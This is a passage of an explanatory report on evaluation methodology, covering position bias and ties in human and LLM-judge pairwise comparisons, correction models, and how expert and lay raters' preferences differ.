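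`fit2 <- update(fit, . ~ . + first_system)`

`anova(fit, fit2, test = "Chisq")`

The second command tests whether the extra terms improve the fit more than chance would. Nine systems add eight extra terms, so the deviance has to fall by more than 15.5. The test needs at least three systems, because two systems give only two win rates, which a single order term already fits perfectly. If the order is balanced within every pair, averaging the log-odds cancels these differences between systems, so they distort the results most when the data are unbalanced.

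In some perceptual tasks, order affects both which item people favour and how well they can tell the two apart. García-Pérez, in *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks*, discusses tests in which people compare a fixed item with a varying one. The curve that links the size of the difference to people's choices can shift sideways, change slope or both when the order is reversed. According to Ellinghaus, Kelber and colleagues, in *The Positive Type B Effect as a Procedural Artefact from Biased Staircases*, people typically notice smaller differences when the fixed item comes first.

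The same could happen in a study that compares every system with a common baseline. An order term allows for a sideways shift but not a change in slope. Fitting the scores separately for each order would reveal one, because the gaps between systems would all be wider in one order than in the other.

Organisers also can't assume that an order effect from one study will apply to the next. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the same model judge favoured the second statement in one political science study and showed almost no preference for either position in another.

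### What to report

Organisers should report how they assigned the order, how often the first output won, and the results for each order. For the example, they could write: "Each prompt appeared equally often in both orders, and each rater saw A first on half the prompts. The first output won 162 of 200 decisive votes. A won 87 of 100 when first and 25 of 100 when second." A reader can calculate the raw win rate, the order effect and the corrected win rate from those figures. If there were ties, organisers should also report the number of ties for each order.

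The assignment rule matters even when the votes are public. For MultiPref, for example, knowing the rule would help show whether the excess of B votes is an order effect.

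## Do AI models used as judges show the same effects of order and ties?

Many model judges are far more sensitive to order than human raters, and their rate of ties depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Both effects are easier to measure in models than in people, because each call to a model can start without any record of the earlier vote.

### Swapping the answers

A researcher sends the model judge the task, two answers labelled only "A" and "B", and an instruction to name the better one, then repeats the request in a separate call with the answers swapped. If the answers come from systems X and Y, the two verdicts can combine in six ways.

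| Verdict when X is A | Verdict when X is B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Consistent verdict for X |
| B | A | Consistent verdict for Y |
| A | A | Strict reversal, first slot both times |
| B | B | Strict reversal, second slot both times |
| Tie | Tie | Consistent tie |
| Tie in one call | A or B in the other | Tie in one order only |

Coverage is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins both times. A judge that always called a tie would be perfectly consistent but have a coverage of zero.

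Papers from 2023 and 2024 had already established that model judges are sensitive to order and most often favour the first answer, according to *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026). That study measured the effect in four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models, including GPT-OSS-120b, wrote the summaries. The researchers limited each summary to about a tenth of the article's length because the judges tended to pick the longer one when lengths varied. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders, both with the article before the summaries and with it after them.

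When judges had to pick a winner, their preference reversed in 24–53% of pairs after the two summaries swapped places. The position they favoured depended on whether the article came before or after the summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary was shown first in both orders in 52.3% of pairs, and whichever was shown second in 1.0%. With the article last, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

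Some reversals would happen even if order had no effect, because a model can give different verdicts on identical prompts. To measure this, the researchers repeated prompts for 50 of the articles, with the article at the end of each prompt. Under forced choice, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 4.1% of its verdicts between identical runs and reversed 32.7% of pairs when the summaries were swapped. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical runs and reversed 23.7% of pairs after a swap, so more than half of its apparent order sensitivity could be ordinary inconsistency. Researchers can separate the two by running each order at least twice.

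### Results across twelve judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges compared each pair in both orders on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call ties. On average, they gave the same verdict in both orders in 64.8% of cases. They chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of cases, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. In the remaining cases, about 16%, they called a tie in one order only. By comparison, the people in *PARIKSHA* gave the same verdict on more than 90% of swapped pairs.

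The averages hide large differences between judges.

| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Same verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 favoured neither slot overall but still changed more than a fifth of its verdicts. GPT-5 slightly favoured the second slot, so the old rule that judges favour the first answer doesn't hold for every model. The strongest judges were almost as consistent as humans. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

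### What an "equal" option changes

A tie option lets a judge call a tie instead of choosing by position. In the summary study, it reduced strict reversals in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But it also let judges call a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other, and the total share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of the eight combinations, including GPT-5-mini with the article first.

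| Outcome | Forced choice | "Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Same summary won both times | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| Same slot won both times | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| Tie in one order only | not possible | 26.4% |
| Tie in both orders | not possible | 12.6% |

With a tie option, strict reversals fell by more than half, but the share of consistent verdicts (counting ties in both orders as consistent) also fell, from 72.9% to 60.8%. Reporting only the reversal rate would make the tie option look like a clear improvement.

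The option to call a tie can affect judges that almost never use it. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its strict reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The added wording in the prompt seems to have strengthened its preference for the first slot. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found that letting older OpenAI models declare ties increased their position bias.

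In the summary study, results improved when judges wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing the two separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Adding both this step and the "equal" option reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44–65%, compared with using separate criteria alone. However, most of the consistent verdicts were ties. Judges called a tie in both orders in 51–67% of comparisons and chose the same summary both times in only 9–29%.

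Whether that trade is good depends on whether the ties are right. Under the plain prompt, pairs of summaries that the judge tied in both orders were somewhat more alike in meaning (average similarity 0.893) than pairs in which it picked a winner both times (0.865). The study collected no human votes, so it can't show whether people would have called the same ties. GPT-4o-mini was still unreliable when it picked a winner. Even with the written analysis, it reversed its choice in 42–51% of the comparisons it decided in both orders, about the rate expected from coin flips.

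A judge's settings also affect its tie rate. When the researchers raised GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the tie rate on identical pairs fell from 12.7% to 2.3%. They ran each setting only once, but a gap that large is a good reason to report the setting alongside the tie rate.

### Random order, both orders or a tie

Suppose a judge must choose between X and Y on 100 prompts, in both orders. X wins both times on 42 prompts and Y on 28. On the other 30, the verdict flips when the order changes, with the judge choosing whichever response comes first on 25 and whichever comes second on five. The same verdicts can produce several win rates.

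| Treatment | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Only the calls with X first | 67% | 33% |
| Only the calls with X second | 47% | 53% |
| Average of both orders | 57% | 43% |
| Flips become ties, worth half a vote each | 57% | 43% |
| Flips become ties, then dropped | 60% | 40% |
| Flips become ties, wins only | 42% | 28% |

Always showing an AI judge the same side first can change which side wins. As with human votes, if the preference in some pairs changes with the order, counting each of those pairs as half a win for each side gives the same result as averaging both orders, while dropping them widens the margin.

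Recording flips as ties shows how many there were, but it discards the strength of a preference, which some judges report as a probability. If a judge gives X an 80% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, the verdict flips, but the average of 60% still favours X. Judges that can call ties also sometimes pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other. Organisers need a rule for scoring these pairs before they see the results. Averaging the two verdicts, with a tie counted as half a vote, gives the winner three-quarters of a vote.

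Choosing one order at random for each prompt takes half as many calls as running both. In the example, its expected result is also 57%. With 1,000 calls, random order on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while both orders on 500 prompts give 1.8, so random order is better here if new prompts are easy to get. If there are only 1,000 prompts but 2,000 calls are feasible, running both orders reduces the standard error to 1.3 points. For the same number of calls, the two methods are equally precise when about half the pairs flip, and running both orders is more precise when more than that flip.

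Running both orders can also make a judge's preferences more coherent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for prompts on which a judge's preferences among three models contradicted one another, for example by forming a cycle. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders produced 17–44% fewer contradictions than a single call in random order. Part of that reduction may come from the extra calls, since they ran each order twice.

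For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced slightly more contradictions than using a random order. Position affected its preferences on more than 96% of prompts, so averaging left many pairs close to 50%, where a small error can change the apparent winner. Averaging removes a constant preference for one position, but it can't show which response is better if the model didn't judge their quality.

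### Correcting the votes with a model

The last remedy is to estimate the order effect statistically. In the example, averaging the log-odds of X's win rates in the two orders gives 57.3%, almost the same as the raw average. The correction matters more when judges are strongly biased or the orders are unbalanced.

Order effects also matter when many systems are rated on one scale. *DIAL*, from September 2026, keeps each judge's order effect in the model because win rates averaged over both orders generally don't fit Bradley–Terry. For example, suppose X would beat Y, and Y would beat Z, 88% of the time without order bias. If a judge favoured the first slot as strongly as Copilot Arena's users did, both win rates would average 79% over the two orders. Bradley–Terry would then predict that X beats Z 94% of the time, but the actual average would be 96%. This error is small, and it would be smaller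 if the systems were closer in quality.

DIAL collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human comparisons, with each pair judged in both orders. To test its correction for order, it selected verdicts from five order-sensitive judges so that the same model in each pair came first 95% of the time. Pooling these verdicts without an order term made predictions of human votes much worse, while DIAL's predictions stayed stable. They also stayed stable when the test added eight artificial judges that voted only by position.

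Even without the order effect, a judge's preferences may differ from people's. DIAL therefore has a second step, which calibrates the judges' shared ranking with a small number of human votes. Ranking 20 chatbots from human votes alone requires estimating 19 differences in score. If people's scores follow the judges' shared ranking, the votes are needed only to estimate one number, which sets how widely the scores are spread. On Chatbot Arena data, this method produced rankings close to the human one, even with so few human votes that a model fitted to those votes alone sometimes gave infinite scores.

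Relying on AI judges fails if they share a preference that people don't have, and collecting more verdicts from the same judges won't fix this. DIAL addresses the problem by testing different weights for the judges' evidence and choosing the one that best predicts human votes not used to fit the model. DIAL does not model ties, so an organiser whose judges can declare ties would need to extend it or convert the ties first.

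*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that removing a model's position bias is not the same as making it agree with people. Six models scored one text at a time by choosing from a list of described scores, and they favoured certain positions in the list. When judging summaries on a five-point scale, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time, although each score appeared equally often in every position.

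The researchers then compared ten verdicts with the list of scores in balanced orders against ten with the list in a fixed order. Balancing detectably improved the correlation with human scores in eight of twelve tests, mostly for strongly biased models, and made no clear difference in the other four. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. The experiment varied the order of the scores, not the order of two answers, so it can't show how much swapping the answers would improve agreement in pairwise comparisons.

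### When both answers are right, or both wrong

A judge with a clear reason to prefer one answer should rely less on superficial features. Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Correct Looks Better* with five sets of questions with known answers. They asked model judges which of two answers was more likely to be correct, without showing them the correct answer or allowing a tie. In about 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong.

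One feature that swayed the judges was what Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer, repeating phrases or adding new questions and answers. They took 500 pairs of echo-free answers to reasoning questions and added echo to one answer in each pair by appending the question and answer three more times. OpenAI's o3 judged the pairs.

| Version | Share choosing answer A |
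|---|---|
| No echo | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

The last two rows differ by 52 points. When exactly one answer was correct, the difference was only 7 points, with a 95% interval from 21 points in the same direction to 6 points in the other. With 108 pairs per version, the interval is too wide to rule out some effect of echo, but correctness clearly mattered more.

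Answer A's 65% share before the change may be an order effect, or the A answers may have been better. Comparing the altered versions with the original still isolates the effect of echo, because the answers stayed in the same positions.

The votes on equally correct answers still contained information about the models. Ranking the models using only those pairs gave an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68 with their true accuracy, compared with 0.80 using all pairs. Less accurate models tended to echo more, so penalising echo helped put the models in the right order. This would fail for an accurate model that often repeats itself, and a developer could raise a model's ranking by removing the repetition without making its answers more accurate.

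### Where human and model votes differ

In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, human annotators called ties much more often than model judges did. They called a tie in 94.6% of judgments about safety and 72.4% of those about truthfulness, but only 13.8% of those about overall quality. When the five best model judges all gave a verdict that the annotator had rejected, 57% of those verdicts named a winner where the annotator had called a tie.

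The human ties are an imperfect standard because a single annotator judged each pair before a reviewer checked the work. Ties on overall quality ranged from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu, which may reflect differences between the annotators as much as between the answers. The annotators also preferred answer A in 58–64% of decisive votes on every criterion except safety. A judge that tends to pick the first answer would therefore agree with them more often in the original order than in the swapped one.

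Human and model judges can agree well when both pick a winner. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with those of three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese. GPT-5-mini saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its scores. Human and model verdicts differed on 67 of 292 pairs, but they named opposite winners in only 20 of those. In the other 47, only one called a tie. When both picked a winner, they chose the same one 88–93% of the time, depending on the language.

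They agreed much less about which pairs were ties. At least one of them called a tie on 94 pairs, but both did on only half of these. The study had only one person per language, so it can't show whether two people would have agreed any better.

In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much lower agreement between users and AI judges when neither could call a tie. Users uploaded their own data and chose between two blinded reports analysing it. Three recent judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Xiaomi matched the users' choices on 66–67% of 500 pairs.

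The lack of a tie option explains part of the gap. If Yoon and colleagues had forced a choice on the 94 pairs that had a tie, and the two sides had then agreed half the time, overall agreement would have been 77%. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. A data report can be better in many ways, and each user knew what they wanted from their own data.

Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They picked the more correct report in 68–78% of these pairs, while users picked it in 41%. The sample is small, and the judges themselves decided which report was more correct.

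## Do experts and non-experts prefer different outputs?

Experts and non-experts often disagree about which of two outputs is better, but experts often disagree with each other too. Over many pairs, the two groups sometimes rank AI systems identically and sometimes prefer different systems. The reasons are hard to separate, partly because studies use the word "expert" for several kinds of rater.

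### What "expert" can mean

A rater may be called an expert because they know the subject, have training in the rating task, or take more care than other raters. These don't always go together. For example, a cardiologist may skim two answers about heart disease that a crowdworker with no medical training reads in full.

Organisers usually screen for subject knowledge by asking for a degree or professional qualification. These criteria can be too broad, since a computer scientist knows only a few branches of computer science well. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts sort questions by whether they fell within, near or outside their field. For a stricter test, the experts wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately and judged the answers.

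Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, screened for all three qualities. They recruited 16 people to compare long research reports written by AI systems. All had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read such texts critically. Raters could return any pair outside their expertise. Before starting, each rater had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs. Someone choosing at random would pass only 0.6% of the time. But a rater who agreed with the researchers on 80% of pairs in the long run would fail 37% of the time, so a test this short can also reject good raters.

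To check that raters were careful, the team hid pairs with known verdicts in every batch, asked for a written reason for each vote, and flagged any pair judged in less than three minutes. Each rater could judge at most 30 pairs a day.

Checking raters with hidden pairs rarely separates knowledge from care, because a careless specialist and a careful novice can both miss the correct verdict. Similarly, the graduate students who checked facts while re-judging Chatbot Arena battles gave GPT-4-Turbo a higher win rate, but this may be due as much to their care as to their knowledge.

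### Experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref

MultiPref had two crowdworkers and two experts judge every pair, and assumed that raters within each group did not vary. But Jha found that the two experts judging a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a disagreement whenever one rater picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and two people choosing at random from "A", "B" and "tie" would disagree 67% of the time. Ties caused most of the disagreement in Casu and colleagues' study and may do so here too.

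A pool of two raters who disagree has no majority. Jha avoided this problem by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because raters agree most readily on easy pairs. The pools probably differ more often on the harder pairs this method leaves out.

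Using all 10,461 pairs requires a rule for cases where the raters within a pool split. The table shows four rules and how many of the six models changed rank under each when Jha switched from one pool's labels to the other's.

| If a pool splits, use | Opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
|---|---|---|
| A tie | 2.5% | 0 |
| B if either rater chose it, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 |
| A if either rater chose it, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 |
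| A if either rater chose it, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 0 |

The 2.5% is low because of its larger denominator, not because the pools agree more. Under the first rule, the pools can name opposite winners only when both are unanimous, so it counts the same 265 or so pairs but divides by 10,461 instead of 2,885. The last rule overstates disagreement. If the experts split between A and B while both crowdworkers choose B, it records the experts as choosing A and counts a reversal, even though one expert agreed with the crowdworkers. The third rule's results may come from MultiPref's excess of B votes.

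Even the 9.2% doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Suppose all four raters came from a single pool, and each had an 82% chance of choosing the better answer. If they were split at random into two pairs, the pairs would name opposite winners in about 9% of the comparisons where both were unanimous. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore produce the whole 9.2%. MT-Bench found a similar rate between its own authors and its recruited experts, although neither group was a lay pool. They named opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous.

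If inconsistency were the only reason the pools disagreed, they should disagree more about closely matched models. Jha sorted all the pairs into three groups by the gap in quality between the models. The pools' labels differed on 48% of pairs in the group with the smallest gaps, 50% in the middle group and 51% in the group with the largest gaps. Inconsistency explains this result less well, but the gap between two models' averages is a poor guide to how close two particular answers are.

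### Why the six-model ranking stayed the same

Both pools ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, and the two groups on MT-Bench did the same with its six. Disagreements about individual pairs can cancel out, since a model that loses some votes when the pool changes may gain others. Switching pools on MultiPref changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and 2.8 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so the matching order was partly luck. Jha puts the chance of a swap between the closest two at 38%.

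When more models share the same range of scores, the gaps between them are smaller and a change of pool is more likely to reorder them. Changing the pool shifts the gap between two models by an amount with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Jha imagined ten models spread evenly over the same 20-point range, about 2.2 points apart. Each neighbouring pair then has about an 80.5% chance of keeping its order. The chance that all nine pairs do so is 0.805⁹, or 0.14, so the chance that at least one model moves is 0.86. With 20 models, that chance is 0.9997.

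These estimates are rough. The method gives 28% for six evenly spaced models but about 61% with the real models' actual gaps, which were uneven. Jha is reassured that resampling the real data also gives 28%, but that matches only the calculation for evenly spaced models. Some of the movement would also happen with any change of raters. Each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons, so its win rate would shift by about one point by chance even if the two pools had identical preferences. The 0.86 is better read as a warning about close rankings than as a measure of how far experts and crowdworkers differ, because the models that swapped would often be nearly equal anyway.

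### Do model judges side with the crowd?

Jha also had three model judges compare pairs of MultiPref answers in both orders. Where the order didn't change a judge's verdict, each judge's verdicts matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts' majority.

| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
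| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The differences were larger than chance would explain, but they shrank to between two and four points when the analysis included pairs on which the judge was inconsistent. Jha first thought noise in the verdicts obscured a stronger preference for the crowd's choices, but dropped the idea because the most consistent judge showed the smallest difference. Another possible explanation is that companies train these models on crowdworkers' votes, but outsiders can't easily check this.

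In some other tasks, models agree with experts more than crowdworkers do. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts, crowdworkers and models rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 qualities. The median weighted kappa with the experts was 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for crowdworkers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for labelling texts in 14 published studies. Krippendorff's alpha with the human coders averaged 0.329 for models and 0.199 for crowdworkers.

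The type of question may explain the conflict. Raters in both of those studies answered set questions about one text at a time, and a model may apply a written definition more faithfully than a hurried crowdworker. MultiPref's raters gave an overall preference, which can depend more on personal taste.

Even among experts, agreement with a model judge may depend on how specialised they are. Hwang and colleagues found that a model judge matched 65.0% of experts' preferences on questions near their field (60 comparisons) and 57.3% on questions they had written themselves (75 comparisons). With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* that model judges agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with clinical psychologists 64%. A claim that a judge "agrees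 with humans" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the raters were.

### How often experts agree with each other

Disagreement between experts limits how well anyone can match them. In Lv and colleagues' study, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and had to pick a winner. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The team made the pairs hard to judge by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

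Agreement varied by topic. The published figures for each topic appear to be kappas. When votes split about evenly between two options, a kappa of κ corresponds to raw agreement of (1 + κ)/2.

| Topic | Kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

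Lv and colleagues point out that claims about law and science are easier to verify. But the whole range is only eight points, and experts disagreed about a quarter of the legal reports.

Hwang and colleagues found only 55.0% agreement among five experts, most of them computer scientists, who ranked scientific reports three at a time. This figure is not comparable with the earlier one because these experts could call ties. Agreement rose to 82.9% when the researchers reduced the penalty for cases where one expert called a tie and another picked a winner. They describe this as giving half credit, but half credit could not have raised the figure above 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs.

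Experts disagree with each other partly because they weigh qualities differently. One expert mostly preferred reports that were more relevant and complete, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims. Experts also agreed less when the reports were similar in quality than when they were clearly good, middling and poor.

Experts' stated criteria only partly explain their choices. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on judgments they couldn't put into words, or they may have described rules they hadn't followed, since they wrote the criteria after scoring.

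### Fiction

The clearest conflict between experts and other readers comes from a blinded test of fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people from postgraduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of passages imitating a well-known author. A trained writer wrote one passage in each pair, and an AI model wrote the other. Raters chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style. Some of the AI passages came from models given only instructions and examples, and others from a version of ChatGPT that the team had trained further on the author's complete works.

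| Share choosing the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, after further training | 58% | 70% |
| Style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Style, after further training | 74% | 80% |

The "instructions only" percentages come from published odds ratios, such as 0.13 for the first figure. Each ratio is the AI passages' odds of winning divided by the human passages' odds, so it equals the square of the AI passages' odds.

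Before the AI had further training, writers and general readers had opposite preferences on quality. General readers had a weak preference for the AI passages, choosing them 57% of the time, well beyond what chance would explain if they had no preference and the expected rate were 50%. They had this preference as a group even though they barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.08, against 0.41 for the writers).

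The trained writers were much less likely to choose passages that a detection program marked as AI-written, while general readers hardly reacted to the same features. The program identified 97% of the AI passages produced before the further training and 3% of those produced after it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared the reasons expert and lay judges gave. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. The experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

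The trained writers had also written the human passages. None of them judged their own work, but they may have favoured a style that their programmes had taught them all.

### Medicine and translation

Medical studies give less consistent results. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors compare AMIE's answers to 100 cases with answers by other eye doctors. AMIE is a medical AI system made by Google. Consultants, the most senior group, chose AMIE's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55%, and residents, the most junior group, in 67%. The researchers suggest that residents liked AMIE's comprehensive answers and consultants preferred more focused ones.

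The evidence for a difference between grades may be weaker than the p-value of 0.0001 implies, because that value assumes every vote is independent. There were only three doctors in each grade, and each judged about 33 cases. If votes by the same doctor had a correlation of 0.2, the z-score for consultants against residents would fall from 4.6 to about 1.7. The doctors had also reviewed a structured version of AMIE's answers in an earlier task, which may have helped them recognise its reasoning.

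Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, found almost no difference between specialists and non-specialists. Ten non-specialist doctors and three cardiologists compared answers to 71 questions about a heart disease. They had to choose one answer each time, and the answers had no source labels. The non-specialists preferred the AI's answers 81.1% of the time and the cardiologists 83.6%. Rates for individual non-specialists ranged from 31.0% to 97.2%, so which non-specialists are recruited could matter far more than whether the raters are specialists.

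When one output is much better than the other, expertise may hardly affect which one raters prefer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the doctors' answers at least 97% of the time.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) reported that professional translators ranked machine translation systems quite differently from crowdworkers and more clearly preferred human translations. The professionals marked individual errors while the crowdworkers gave overall scores, so the difference may come partly from the rating method.

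### Errors, values or noise?

Experts could differ from other raters because they notice errors that others miss, value different things, or vote less noisily. Noise alone can shrink a preference but not reverse it. Suppose experts prefer system A 70% of the time, and lay raters have the same taste but choose at random on half of the pairs. The lay win rate for A would be 60%, and more guessing would never take it below 50%. MultiPref's matching rankings are consistent with a difference in noise alone, but the fiction results are not.

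The evidence that experts notice more errors is mixed. In the comparison of answers about medicines, the expert found factual errors in 55.7% of ChatGPT's answers, the beginner in 45.7% and the advanced evaluator in 32.9%, so detection didn't rise steadily with experience. The missed errors hardly changed the votes because the doctors' answers were much better. Missed errors would matter more if the faulty answer were otherwise more attractive.

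Different values explain the eye doctors' preferences better than different knowledge does. Before seeing AMIE's answers, the residents put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases and the consultants in 83%, so it is unlikely that the residents preferred AMIE because they knew less about these cases. The fiction study is harder to interpret. Trained writers may notice clichés that other readers miss, or both groups may notice them and only the writers mind.

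More raters per pair would help separate these explanations. With four experts and four crowdworkers on each pair, researchers could compare how often two experts disagree with two other experts with how often they disagree with two crowdworkers. If the rates were similar, noise would be enough to explain the difference between pools. Researchers could measure noise more directly by showing each rater some pairs twice.

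Researchers could then give a random half of the lay raters a list of each answer's factual errors, prepared by specialists. If those raters voted more like experts, the other lay raters were probably missing the errors. If they still preferred the same answers as the other lay raters, they probably valued something other than accuracy. Offering a different random group more time and pay would test whether taking more care changes how lay raters vote.

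### When lay raters are the better choice

Lay raters are often the right pool when lay people will use the output. A publisher that sells thrillers to the general public needs to know what general readers like, even if trained writers would dislike it. For the same reason, it makes sense that GDPval uses professionals to judge work meant for their fields.

Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that experts can misjudge an audience. In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support rated how understood and cared for they felt. The crowd matched these ratings more closely than the experts did on six of nine qualities, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers warn that the crowd and the support-seekers may only have shared a habit of giving high scores. A pairwise comparison would reduce that problem, because a rater with this habit would tend to favor both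 responses.

Training may not turn lay raters into experts either. In another of the four datasets, crowdworkers had an hour of training but still agreed less with the experts than the experts did with one another. Hwang and colleagues suggest using people with some knowledge of a field, rather than its most specialized experts, to predict what general users will think.

Lay approval is much weaker evidence than expert approval that an answer is correct. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five doctors rated AI models' answers to patients' questions. The lay people rated every model favourably and barely distinguished between them. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated those answers as more accurate and complete. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports that lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on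 legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers, though this doesn't show that the model's advice was sound.

For medical or legal answers, organisers can ask specialists to check whether each answer is correct and lay people to choose the one they find clearer and more useful. They should report the two results separately, because averaging them could hide the fact that a popular answer is wrong.

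## How should votes be analysed when raters differ in expertise?

The best analysis depends on how the raters differ. If experts and lay raters share a ranking but the experts vote more consistently, giving the experts more weight makes the result more precise. If the two groups prefer different systems, reweighting the votes only changes whose preferences count more, so the analyst has to decide whose preferences the study should measure.

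### Two cases that pooling confuses

Suppose that 20 experts and 80 lay raters each compare systems A and B once. In one study, everyone shares the same ranking, but the experts follow it more closely. A rater's discrimination, written θ, multiplies the difference in score:

log [p / (1 − p)] = θ(λA − λB)

If a rater with a θ of 1 would choose A 70% of the time, the score difference is 0.847. With that difference, an expert with a θ of 1.5 chooses A 78% of the time, and a lay rater with a θ of 0.5 chooses it 60% of the time. In another study, the groups want different things, and experts choose A 40% of the time while lay raters choose it 65% of the time.

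| A's win rate | Experts | Lay raters | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ranking, different noise | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Split preferences | 40% | 65% | 60% |

A sample of 100 votes is too small to distinguish 64% from 60%, but the two results would respond differently to a change in who votes. A wins with any mix of raters if they share a ranking, but if their preferences are split, B wins once experts make up more than 60% of the raters.

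### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

Several methods try to learn how reliable each rater is from the votes alone. The oldest comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often different people make mistakes in patient records when the true answers are unknown. Applied to pairwise votes, their model assumes that each pair has a hidden right answer c, and gives each rater k a table of probabilities:

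P(rater k votes v, if the right answer is c) = eₖ[v, c]

The estimation starts with the majority vote on each pair as the current answer. The analyst calculates how often each rater matches the current answers, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to accurate raters. The analyst repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first votes for A and the others for B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are

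(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4

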